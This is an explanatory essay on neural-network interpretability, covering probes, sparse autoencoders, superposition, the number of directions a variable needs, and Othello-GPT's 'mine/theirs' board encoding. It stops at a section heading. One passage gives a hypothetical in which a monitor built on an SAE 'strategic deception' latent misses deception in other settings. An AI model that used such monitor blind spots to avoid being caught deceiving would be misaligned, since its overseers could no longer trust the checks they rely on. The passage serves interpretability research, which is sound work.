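# Matching variables in the data to features inside a neural network

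## Variables in the data, features in the model, features found by a tool

Interpretability researchers study the inside of trained neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted in training rather than from hand-written rules. Many of their findings match something inside a network with something in the world. Suppose an analyst examines a language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, whose training data included many weather reports. The analyst finds a unit that is strongly active on reports of hot days and inactive on reports of cold ones, and concludes that it represents the day's temperature. The unit's activity is evidence for this conclusion, but the conclusion can still be wrong because it treats a variable in the data, a feature in the model and a feature found by a tool as the same thing, and they may differ.

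The day's temperature is a *data-generating variable*, a quantity in the process that produced the data, described in terms a person understands. It influenced the reporters' choice of words, and would have done so even if nobody had trained a network on their reports. A *model feature* is a quantity that the network's later computations use to produce an output. An *extracted feature* is what an analysis tool returns as a feature after processing the network's internal numbers. Our analyst compared an extracted feature with a data-generating variable and drew a conclusion about a model feature.

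Papers define "feature" differently, which makes it easy to confuse variables in the data, features in the model and features found by a tool. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for a geometric structure inside the network that predicts a concept and also causally affects its expression. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), a feature is one number in a layer's output or one unit of the analysis tool. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that such units are "commonly interpreted as features used by the model". That interpretation treats a feature found by a tool as a feature in the model, which requires separate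 evidence.

### Activation vectors and directions

At each layer, and for each position in the input, a network holds a list of numbers called the activation vector. Real ones have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two entries are enough to show the arithmetic. Say that the network stores temperature along the direction t = (0.6, 0.8) and humidity along the direction m = (0.8, −0.6). A direction is a vector of length one, and these two are perpendicular. On a day with temperature strength 2 and humidity strength 1, in whatever units the network works with, the activation vector is

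h = 2 · (0.6, 0.8) + 1 · (0.8, −0.6) = (2.0, 1.0)

A later layer recovers the temperature with a dot product, multiplying matching entries and adding the results: 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2.0. The same operation with m returns the humidity, 1.0. The first unit holds 0.6 times the temperature plus 0.8 times the humidity, and neither unit is the temperature itself. In reports from a place where hot days are also humid, though, the first unit would correlate very well with the thermometer reading.

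The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store concepts as directions, which are scaled by their strengths and added together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote that features with values x₁, x₂, … and directions W₁, W₂, … produce the activation vector x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. Only the step from values to activation vector is linear; a feature's value may be a complicated, nonlinear function of the input text. One reason to expect this kind of storage is that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step.

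Researchers disagree about how much of a network the hypothesis covers. A strong version says that all features are directions, and a weak version says that some are. Against the strong version, Lee and colleagues list studies that found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles, which take two dimensions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) responded to such findings by separating two claims that the original wording had merged, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. A circle contradicts the first claim but not the second, because it can still add to other features and grow or shrink with intensity. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because it allows for features that are not directions.

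Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim tied to one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset. They include the dataset because GloVe, a set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines the hypothesis only with respect to a chosen list of interpretable properties. A claim about the weather model would need to specify the layer, the reports, and whether "temperature" means the day's average or its afternoon peak.

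### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a classifier or regression that an analyst trains, with labels, to read a variable from activation vectors. To probe for temperature, an analyst would collect vectors from a few thousand reports with known thermometer readings, then fit weights w and an offset b so that w · h + b is close to the reading for each vector h. A good fit shows that the information is present and easy to read, but not that any later layer uses it. Lee and colleagues draw this distinction by separating the *formation* of a representation from its *use*.

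Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, describes a hypothetical layer with one unit for every combination of colour and shape, such as red circle, red square and green circle. A linear probe for "red" will succeed, because it can add up all the units for red things. But the layer has a separate code for each combination, and Olah does not think it should count as having a "red" feature.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active units out of a large set. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) gives the usual form, which in simplified notation is

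f = σ(E·h + b)  (encoder)

ĥ = D·f + c  (decoder)

The matrices E and D and the offsets b and c come from training, and σ is a nonlinear function that sets negative or small values to zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one *latent*, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction. There are usually many more latents than entries in h. In a common version, training minimises the average of

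‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f)

where the first term, the reconstruction loss, measures how far the rebuilt vector lies from the original, and the second pushes most latents to zero. The quantity that analysts actually want to keep small is L0, the average number of latents active on one input. But L0 has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, as Barez and colleagues explain, so it gives training nothing to follow, and the sum of strengths stands in for it. The columns of D usually have a fixed length of one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns, with no gain in sparsity.

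Take the vector h = (2.0, 1.0) again. An SAE with latents along t and m rebuilds it with strengths 2 and 1, for a penalty of 3λ. An SAE with a latent along (0.894, 0.447) rebuilds it just as well with a single strength of 2.24, for a penalty of 2.24λ. If hot, humid days in that proportion are common enough in the data, training favours the second solution. Its latent means "hot and humid", even if every later layer uses temperature and humidity separately. Such merging is one of several ways the tool can add a mismatch that the network did not have.

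### How variables map onto model features

Suppose now that the tool is perfect and the model features are in plain view. Temperature may still have no single counterpart among them.

| Relation | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | One variable, one feature, and the feature tracks nothing else | A feature is on exactly when the text has just closed an HTML paragraph |
| One-to-many | Several features share one variable | One feature covers cold to mild, another mild to hot |
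| Many-to-one | One feature merges several variables | Temperature, humidity and wind feed a single "unpleasant outside" feature |
| Many-to-many | Several features each depend on several variables | "Muggy" and "crisp" each mix temperature with humidity |
| Change of variables | The features carry the same information in other terms | "My disc" and "your disc" replace "black disc" and "white disc" |

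A change of variables loses no information if it can be reversed. In the board game Othello, for example, anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" and "yours" into "black" and "white". But the change can still make a true match look like a failure. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a network trained on Othello moves, in which linear probes for black against white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for mine against yours reached 99%. Anyone who had tried only the black-against-white probes might have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

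A variable that the network spreads over several directions is easy to confuse with a variable whose one direction overlaps with others. In the one-to-many example, either feature alone misses half of the temperature scale, so the analyst has to find both. A linear probe may return their sum as a single direction, which hides the split. To show overlap, we can add wind, stored along (1, 0), to the two-entry vector at strength 1. The activation vector becomes (3.0, 1.0), and its dot product with t rises from 2.0 to 2.6. Temperature still has exactly one direction, but the reading needs correcting because the extra 0.6 is interference from the wind. Three directions cannot all be perpendicular in two dimensions. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition, and it is one of several causes of mismatch.

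The relation also depends on which variable one starts from. In Olah's layer with a unit for every coloured shape, "red circle" maps one-to-one to a unit, while "red" maps one-to-many. A layer with separate units for colours and shapes reverses this.

The relations in the table can also hold between model features and extracted features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents fitted to points on a circle. Each latent fires on its own arc, so the largest SAE splits one two-dimensional feature into 24 extracted features. If no latent in the weather model follows the thermometer well, the cause may be the way the network encodes temperature or the tool itself, and we can't tell which from the poor score alone.

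### Structure that the network never uses

A tool can also extract a feature that corresponds to no feature in the model. Suppose a network computes some function of two numbers, x and y. Every pair in the data happens to lie on one complicated curve, but the network's computation doesn't use this fact, and its weights handle x and y as independent inputs. The curve, or a bent copy of it, will still appear in the activation vectors, because activations are functions of the inputs. A flexible enough probe for position along the curve can score very well, and an SAE with enough latents will split the curve into short segments and return each segment as a feature.

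Position along the curve is a feature of the activations, not of the model. Features of the activations give the shortest description of the activation vectors, while features of the model give the simplest graph of which quantities feed into which, from input to output. The two sets may agree, but the activations at a single layer are not enough to determine whether they do. There is a general reason to expect them to differ, because real data contain far more regularities than a finite network can exploit, and many of the unused ones still appear in the activations.

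The online post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* extends the worry to language models with two thought experiments. In the first, an SAE trained on text that includes Wikipedia learns a latent for Wikipedia's citation style, although the model under study was never trained on Wikipedia. In the second, an SAE trained on transcripts of strategy games learns a "strategic deception" latent, while the model actually uses something closer to "power dynamics". A monitor built on that latent would miss deception in other settings. The post calls for features that can be recognised from the weights without access to the full dataset. Both examples are hypothetical, and how often real tools behave this way is an empirical question.

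I think extracting features is worthwhile even if the network divides things up differently, because it describes what the activations distinguish in words people understand. Checking each extracted feature's effect on the output can also weed out the unused ones. This justifies saying that the activations carry the day's temperature, but saying that the network represents the temperature with a particular unit still requires evidence about what later layers do.

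### What "human-interpretable" assumes

The process that generates the data usually does not have one fixed list of variables. For example, temperature and relative humidity together determine the dew point, and temperature and dew point together determine the relative humidity (at ordinary pressures), so either pair describes the same weather equally well. We may prefer one pair, but if nothing in training favors it, a network may learn the other pair or some mixture that has no name.

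Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that humans understand, but were dissatisfied because a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that nobody has yet described. They also saw a problem with counting any function of the input as a feature. "Cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures, even though the two pairs contain the same information. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat human interpretability as a property that only some concepts have. Interpretability is also separate from linearity, since a network could store everything as directions that mean nothing to a person, or store familiar concepts in a nonlinear format. A failed match with temperature may therefore mean only that the analyst and the network use different variables.

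### The order of work

It follows that a claim like the one about temperature needs some work before anyone runs a tool. An analyst who starts from the extracted features can find a story for almost any result. A safer order is this:

1. Predict the mapping. From the network's task and architecture, work out whether temperature could have a single direction or would need several.
2. Find which variables the network uses. A model that only ever has to choose between "cold", "mild" and "hot" might track warmth relative to the season rather than degrees.
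3. Extract candidates with a probe, an SAE or another tool.
4. Score each candidate against the thermometer, including how often it fires on the wrong days and how often it stays silent on the right ones.
5. Compare the score with baselines, such as the same tool applied to a network with random weights.
6. Intervene. Change the candidate's value inside the network and check whether "hot" gives way to "cold" as predicted, while unrelated predictions stay where they were.

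## How many directions a variable needs

An analyst can often predict whether a network could give temperature a single direction from the network's required outputs alone. The reasoning is easiest to follow in a very small language model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer (transformers are the usual architecture for language models) and found many latents that people could interpret. Even a perfect SAE can also return latents that make no sense, because the architecture limits what one direction can do to the output. When tom angsten, a contributor to the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, tried to replicate the work, such latents looked at first like signs of a bug or a badly tuned SAE.

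### What one direction can do to the output

A language model ends by giving every token in its vocabulary (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

P(j) = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

In a one-layer model, only fixed weights lie between the neurons and the logits, apart from a rescaling step. A feature with strength a therefore adds a times a fixed list of numbers, l, to the logits. If everything else in the network contributes the list c, then

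z = a·l + c

For any two tokens j and k, the denominator of the softmax cancels and leaves

P(j) / P(k) = exp(cⱼ − cₖ) · exp(a·(lⱼ − lₖ))

With c held fixed, this ratio rises with a if lⱼ is larger than lₖ, falls if lⱼ is smaller, and stays constant if they are equal, so it can't rise over one part of the range and fall over another.

The restriction never matters for a binary variable. Suppose that after a closing paragraph tag in HTML, the next token is a line break 60% of the time, an opening tag 30% and a space 10%. The feature has strength 1 after such a tag and 0 elsewhere, so l needs to produce only one distribution. It can do this by adding 20.00, 19.31 and 18.21 to the three logits. These values make an opening tag half as likely as a line break, since exp(−0.69) ≈ 0.5, and a space about a sixth as likely, since exp(−1.79) ≈ 0.17. They are also large enough to make the probability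 of every other token negligible.

### Cold, mild and hot

Temperature is harder. Suppose that the weather reports often contain the phrase "The temperature that day was", and that the next word is always "cold", "mild" or "hot", with these probabilities:

| Day | cold | mild | hot | mild ÷ cold | hot ÷ cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Mild | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 1 |
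| Hot | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 3 | 16 |

The mild-to-cold ratio climbs from 0.19 on cold days to 8 on mild days and then drops to 3 on hot days, so no single feature whose strength rises with temperature can produce it. A single feature whose strength depends on temperature in some other way also fails. Since 3 lies between 0.19 and 8, the mild-to-cold ratios require the strength on hot days to lie between the strengths on cold and mild days. The hot-to-cold ratios require the strength on mild days to lie between the other two, so a single feature can't produce both sets of ratios.

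Two directions are enough. The first adds (−1, 0, 1) to the logits of "cold", "mild" and "hot", with strength −1.39 on cold days, 0 on mild days and 1.39 on hot days. The second adds (0, 1, 0), with strength 2.37 on mild days and 0 otherwise. A constant (0, −0.29, 0) is also added every day. On a cold day the logits are then (1.39, −0.29, −1.39). Their exponentials are 4, 0.75 and 0.25, and dividing by their total of 5 gives the required probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

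In this solution the first feature follows the thermometer perfectly, but it doesn't explain the output. If only that feature is raised, starting from a cold day, the most likely word changes from "cold" to "hot" without ever being "mild". Halfway through, "mild" has a probability of 27%, compared with 80% in the data. Other pairs of features would fit equally well, such as one that is active on mild and hot days and another that is active only on hot days. The output therefore determines how many directions the network needs, but not which ones it will learn.

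One direction can be enough even when "mild" is most likely in the middle of the range. Suppose the logits for cold, mild and hot are (0, 1 + t, 2t), where t is −2 on cold days, 0 on mild days and 2 on hot days. The probability of "mild" rises from 0.27 to 0.58 and then falls back to 0.27. But the mild-to-cold ratio, exp(1 + t), rises throughout, from 0.37 to 20, and so does the hot-to-mild ratio. The single direction (0, 1, 2), with strength t, produces these logits as long as something adds the constant (0, 1, 0).

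To supply that constant, the network needs a feature that marks the context, here the phrase about the day's temperature, and adds 1 to the logit of "mild" whenever it is on. Without this feature, the probability of "mild" could never exceed one third. A bias built into the output wouldn't work because it would make "mild" likelier in every text, including recipes and computer code. So the network uses two features in this phrase, only one of which depends on the temperature.

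### Counting the directions

The same reasoning gives a rule for any variable and any set of next tokens:

1. For each value of the variable, take the logarithms of the token probabilities.
2. Subtract the entry for one reference token from all the others. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so this discards nothing that matters.
3. Subtract the list for one reference value of the variable from the remaining lists, because a context feature can supply whatever they all share.
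4. Count the independent directions among the lists that are left, which is the rank of the matrix they form.

With "cold" as the reference token and the cold day as the reference value, the table gives (3.75, 2.77) for the mild day and (2.77, 5.55) for the hot day. Neither is a multiple of the other, so temperature needs two directions. For the logits (0, 1 + t, 2t), the same calculation gives (2, 4) and (4, 8). The second is twice the first, so one direction is enough.

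The rule works because k features plus a constant can only produce points in a flat space of k dimensions. If the log-probabilities all lie in such a space, k directions that span it will reproduce them, with each point's coordinates as the feature strengths. The log-probabilities may trace a complicated curve as temperature varies smoothly, but the number of directions needed depends only on the dimension of the smallest flat space containing that curve.

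The number of directions can never exceed the number of tokens minus one, or the number of values minus one. A binary variable thus needs at most one direction, and three tokens never call for more than two. A variable that shifts the odds among thousands of words could need far more. (All of this assumes that no probability is exactly zero, which would take an infinitely negative logit.)

A trained network may also use an approximation. The closest fit with a constant and the single direction (−1, 0, 1) gives "mild" a probability of 63% on mild days and 24% on the others, instead of 80% and 15%. If the phrase is rare, a second direction may not improve predictions enough to be worth using.

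### What the argument leaves out

Most transformers rescale the activation vector to a standard size just before computing the logits. A strong feature then shrinks the contribution of everything else, and the difference between two logits can take a form such as (a + 1)/√(a² + 1). This rises from 1 at a = 0 to 1.41 at a = 1, then falls back towards 1 as a grows. Rescaling can therefore make a ratio fall when, according to the derivation, it must keep rising. The effect is weak when the feature is only a small part of the vector.

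In a deeper network, later neurons can turn a single temperature direction in an early layer into several patterns of logits. Temperature might therefore have one direction in the third layer and two in the last, so a prediction about the number of directions holds only for a particular place in the network. For the same reason, shallow networks may need more features per variable than deep ones, which weakens the hope that small models are easier to interpret.

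The rule also allows negative strengths, while most SAE latents can't go below zero. The strengths −1.39, 0 and 1.39 can become 0, 1.39 and 2.77 if a context feature adjusts the constant to match. Without that adjustment, the network may need one feature for "colder than mild" and another for "hotter than mild", which would give it more features than dimensions. The rule also assumes that earlier layers can compute whatever strengths the fit requires. The argument's author calls the evidence weak, and how far the argument applies to models trained on real text is an open question. The argument is a sound way to rule out a one-to-one match at the last layer, but it gives little support for claiming that one exists.

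### Sharing dimensions with other variables

A variable that needs only one direction may still have to share its part of the activation space. The standard demonstration of superposition is the toy model that Elhage and colleagues built in 2022. Its inputs are lists of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list x into m numbers, fewer than n, and tries to rebuild it:

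h = W·x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)², where the weight Iᵢ sets the importance of feature i. Since the experimenters chose the features, they could see what happened to each one.

With five features in two dimensions and no sparsity, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented the four most important features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features shared dimensions more as sparsity increased, while their importance determined which ones kept a dimension to themselves and which were dropped. A variable that matters little to the task may therefore have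 no direction.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small calculation to show why sharing a direction can reduce error. Suppose two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network stores them in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, except when both features are 1. They then cancel and both outputs are 0, so the expected squared error is 2p². If the network instead uses h only for f₁ and always outputs 0 for f₂, the error is p. At p = 0.05, sharing reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005, but above p = 0.5 it increases the error.

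In the same example, at p = 0.05, the ReLU reading explains about 95% of each feature's variance, but the best linear regression from h explains only 50%, however rare the features become. A mediocre fit from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a variable is missing. Shi and colleagues also place three features in a plane at 120° to each other. If only one is on, a ReLU recovers it exactly, but if all three are on equally, they add up to zero, and no method can distinguish that case from an empty input.

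### Why no neuron has to match

In the pentagon, every feature has exactly one direction, but five features share two neurons, so at least some neurons must respond to several features. If all five directions have length one and one feature is on at strength 1, the dot products with the other features' directions are 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two features further away. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a small negative offset in b removes these positive ones. The network can then recover each feature with little error, but an analyst who inspects one neuron at a time sees only mixtures of features.

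A network can have mixed neurons without using superposition. In the earlier two-entry vector, both units mixed temperature with humidity even though their directions were perpendicular. Because of such cases, Shi and colleagues define superposition by overlapping directions whose values a decoder can still recover, not by how neurons behave.

A neuron can also mix features without superposition, because the mixture lowers the loss. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly when A is present but otherwise has three equally likely options, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for either A or B, the model always has two equally likely options, and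 the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. The neuron therefore ends up representing "A or B".

### When variables occur together

The basic 2022 experiments used independent features, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat geometry was partly a quirk of their toy model. They also tried pairs of features that always switch on together. The model gave these features perpendicular directions when it had room and placed them side by side when it had less. When the features were less sparse, the model could collapse a pair a and b into a single direction for (a + b)/√2, losing the difference between them. A weather network short of space might merge temperature and humidity into one feature in the same way. An SAE can also merge variables that the network keeps separate, but here the network itself has merged them, so no tool could separate them at that layer.

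More recent work has moved to correlations from real text. Prieto and colleagues recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of a Wikipedia corpus, and trained an autoencoder of the 2022 design to rebuild these lists from far fewer numbers. Its estimate for word i is

xᵢ′ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²·xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)·xⱼ + bᵢ)

The sum in the middle is the interference from other words. The 2022 account treats it as noise for the ReLU to filter out, but when words are correlated, it can carry useful evidence. For example, "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas". The contributions of all twelve months nearly cancel, so a passage that lists the whole year doesn't produce a false "Christmas". A linear decoder recovered 98% of the months' variance, even though no two of their directions were perpendicular.

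"Beatles" and the band members' surnames had explained variance above 0.5 in real passages, but close to zero when the researchers switched on each word alone. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. An analyst who checked a claimed match by activating the "Beatles" direction alone would see almost no response and might wrongly conclude that the autoencoder hadn't learned the word.

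How much a network relies on such help depends on its size and training. Filtering out interference requires a direction of roughly unit length for every word, so the squared weights add up to about the number of words, 10,000. A solution that projects all the words onto the main correlations in the data needs a total of only m, the number of dimensions. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours the solution with the smaller total. Prieto and colleagues found clusters of related words in a network with 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back.

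Both mechanisms can operate in one network. In an 800-dimensional model, the 522 most frequent words passed a test for linear recovery, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder. The autoencoder in this experiment differs greatly from a language model, because it only rebuilds its input and uses the same matrix to write and to read. Prieto and colleagues also don't fully explain when each mechanism dominates. But the results make it unsafe to assume, as in the 2022 picture, that a network will keep the directions of related variables as far apart as it can.

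### One feature for each combination

Limits on the output can also make a network merge variables that it has ample room to store separately. Suppose a report mentions a northerly or southerly wind, and the next word is "cold" or "warm". In Norway northerly winds are cold, and in Australia they are warm. Let the logarithm of P(cold)/P(warm) be:

| | Norway | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Northerly wind | +2 | −2 |
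| Southerly wind | −2 | +2 |

If the last layer has separate features for wind and country, their contributions to the logits add. The top-left and bottom-right cells would then have the same sum as the other two cells, because each pair includes each wind and each country once. But one sum is 4 and the other is −4, so the neurons have to compute the combination of wind and country. Their outputs then contain features such as "northerly wind in a Norwegian report".

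Bricken and colleagues found latents of this type in their one-layer model and called them "token in context" features, because each responds to a particular token in a particular kind of text. They suggested that such features lower the loss by giving the model finer control over the next token. Storing combinations takes more features, however. A network needs 70 features to store 50 tokens and 20 contexts separately, but 1,000 to store every combination. An analyst looking for "northerly wind" in the last layer would find it split across features for different countries. A deeper network could represent wind and country separately in its early layers and combine them later.

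### A direction that only later layers single out

The features discussed so far all leave some trace in the activation vectors. A network's useful direction can also be one that nothing in the activations marks as special. Suppose that ten ReLU neurons receive a number x and that the network has to output x². It adds up the ten activations with suitable weights, which approximates the curve with straight segments. Three neurons are enough to show the arithmetic for x between 0 and 3:

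x² ≈ ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2)

At x = 3 the activations are (3, 2, 1), and the sum is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. At x = 2.5 the sum is 6.5, while the true value is 6.25.

The next layer reads only the direction (1, 2, 2), up to scale. The first neuron equals x over this range, so an analyst who compared neurons with variables would report a perfect match with x, although the network uses x². Twice the first neuron minus the second goes through 0, 2, 3 and 4 as x goes from 0 to 3. This quantity increases almost linearly with x, but a change along its direction has no effect on the output, because (2, −1, 0) is perpendicular to (1, 2, 2). Principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, gives roughly (0.78, 0.57, 0.26) for the four whole-number inputs, about 36° away from the direction the network reads.

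With ten neurons, there are nine perpendicular directions that don't affect the next layer, and most tools that use only the activations have no basis for picking out the tenth. In this small case, the gradient of the output with respect to the activations identifies the right direction, since it is (1, 2, 2) for every x. A large layer would be much harder to untangle. If 40,000 neurons computed 80,000 functions with ten neurons each, an average neuron would take part in 20 of them, and the useful directions would overlap with one another and with the unused ones. An SAE trained on that layer could return many latents that seem related to some function but don't align with the quantity that later layers use.

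## Which variables the network uses instead of ours

The ten-neuron network did not use x itself, even though x was easy to find in its activations. Conversely, a variable can seem to be missing because the network stores a different one that carries the same information. The first sign is usually that a linear probe for the variable does badly, while a more flexible probe, typically a small network with one layer of ReLU neurons, does well on the same activation vectors.

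Such a gap has at least three explanations, and the two accuracies alone aren't enough to tell them apart. The network may store the variable in a nonlinear format that its later layers can read. It may instead store other variables as ordinary directions, and the flexible probe may compute the analyst's variable from those. Or the activations may hold little more than the raw input, so that the probe does the whole computation.

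### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A legal move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can therefore change squares on the far side of the board.

In *Emergent world representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on lists of moves such as "D3, E3" from randomly played legal games. It never received a board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves almost without error. Nonlinear probes could then classify each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 20.4% for linear probes. On an untrained network, the nonlinear probes had an error rate of 26.2%, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan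 and Søgaard, 2025). Li and colleagues also edited the trained network's activations until the nonlinear probe returned a different board, and the predicted moves changed to match that board. The network therefore seemed to use a board that it stored nonlinearly.

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes how he reached a different conclusion. While looking for neurons with a readable function, he noticed some that fired on every other move. One seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when D1 was black and E2 was white. Black plays the odd-numbered moves, so in both cases D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held a disc of the player about to move. Nanda then trained linear probes for colour on the odd-numbered moves alone. The probes were almost perfect on those moves, and they worked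 reasonably well on the even-numbered moves once he reversed their outputs.

The network stores discs as "mine" and "theirs" rather than black and white, so one set of weights can apply the rule for legal moves on every turn. It predicts the moves of both players, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it and which belong to the opponent.

### Colour as a product of two signs

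For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour, with +1 for black, is then c = s · m:

| | Mine (m = +1) | Theirs (m = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Black to move (s = +1) | black | white |
| White to move (s = −1) | white | black |

If the network stores s and m as directions, a linear probe can only add their contributions, as in the earlier example of wind and country. The probe's readings for the two black cells must then add up to the same total as its readings for the two white cells, so no choice of weights can make the readings positive for black and negative for white.

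A flexible probe needs only two hidden neurons:

c = ReLU(s + m) + ReLU(−s − m) − 1

This equals 1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ. Nanda suspected that the original flexible probes had learned something similar.

The failure is easy to miss because the linear probe for black, white and empty still scores about 75%. Discs cover slightly more than half of the board in an average position, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 0.47 + 0.53/2, or 73%. The linear probe could therefore score 75% while detecting little more than which squares are empty.

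*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) compared the encodings layer by layer. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured them again on the same trained network. The 2023 column gives the best layer for each probe.

| Probe | Labels | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| Flexible | black, white, empty | 98.7% | 89.2% |
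| Linear | mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Flexible | mine, theirs, empty | not given | 98.5% |

Garg used only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the earlier work, and treats his accuracies as lower bounds. With so little data, the flexible probe fell well behind on colour but not on ownership. This is what we would expect if the probe had to learn the product to get colour but could read ownership directly. Garg also found that a predictor given only who placed each disc, ignoring later flips, reached 80%, which is higher than the linear colour probe's accuracy.

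The same pattern appears in separately trained networks. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and could linearly read colour with 75–76% accuracy and ownership with up to 99.5%. They also trained a network with one layer and one attention head, which played legal moves about 95% of the time. Ownership was linearly readable there too, but changing its representation had little effect on the predicted moves.

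In the original network, ownership does affect the predictions. Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 positions, chose a disc to flip in each, and pushed the activations at every layer along the matching "mine" or "theirs" direction. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The push reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as the original editing method, which was much more complicated.

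### Variables that nobody listed

Nanda and colleagues found that, besides ownership, the network stores another variable that a person might overlook, which is whether the latest move flipped a given disc. Subtracting this "flipped" direction for one disc reduced the errors on the correspondingly altered board from 1.69 to 0.49. A human player can see the flips by comparing two boards, but a transformer with eight layers can't update a board step by step through 60 moves. Nanda and colleagues regard the variable as a clue to how the network computes the board instead.

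From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes has the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler variable such as "empty and next to an opponent's disc" might be enough. The board still matters in these positions, because editing the network's representation of it still changed the predictions as intended.

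Even the successful directions may have a simpler description. Three labels for each of 64 squares give 192 probe directions, which a standard analysis treats as unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that builds all of them from one vector per square, rₛ, and one vector per label, f꜀. It first turns the activation vector into a matrix B, and then scores each pairing as

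score(s, c) = rₛᵀ · B · f꜀

where s is now the square and c the label. With 64 numbers per square vector and two per label vector, this probe can imitate any set of linear probes, so its close match with them is unsurprising. More telling is that it still reached 99% accuracy with 52 numbers per square, which means that the squares share some directions. The square vectors also formed a curved surface that followed the board's rows and columns. But going from 64 to 52 is a small saving, and the evidence that the network itself works with separate "square" and "owner" variables is correspondingly limited.

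### Probabilities in place of hidden states

In Othello the moves determine the board exactly. Text rarely determines the process behind it so completely. Suppose that the weather alternates between settled and unsettled spells, which the daily reports never mention. A spell continues from one day to the next with probability 0.9, and it rains on 20% of settled days and 80% of unsettled ones. Starting from even odds, a report of rain raises the probability of an unsettled spell to 0.8. The spell might end overnight, so the probability for tomorrow is

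0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

and the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 0.64. A second day of rain would raise the 0.74 to 0.84.

A network has to track this probability to predict rain as well as possible. The probabilities of the hidden states, given everything observed so far, are called a belief state. The network can't observe the spell itself, and after one rainy day even the best possible predictor would misidentify it one time in five. An analyst who labels each day with its true spell will therefore get a mediocre probe score even from a flawless network, and should label each day with the calculated probability instead.

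A belief about two hidden states takes one number to describe, because the probabilities add up to one. A belief about three states takes two numbers, which give its position in a triangle, and a belief about d states takes d − 1.

### Separate beliefs or one joint belief

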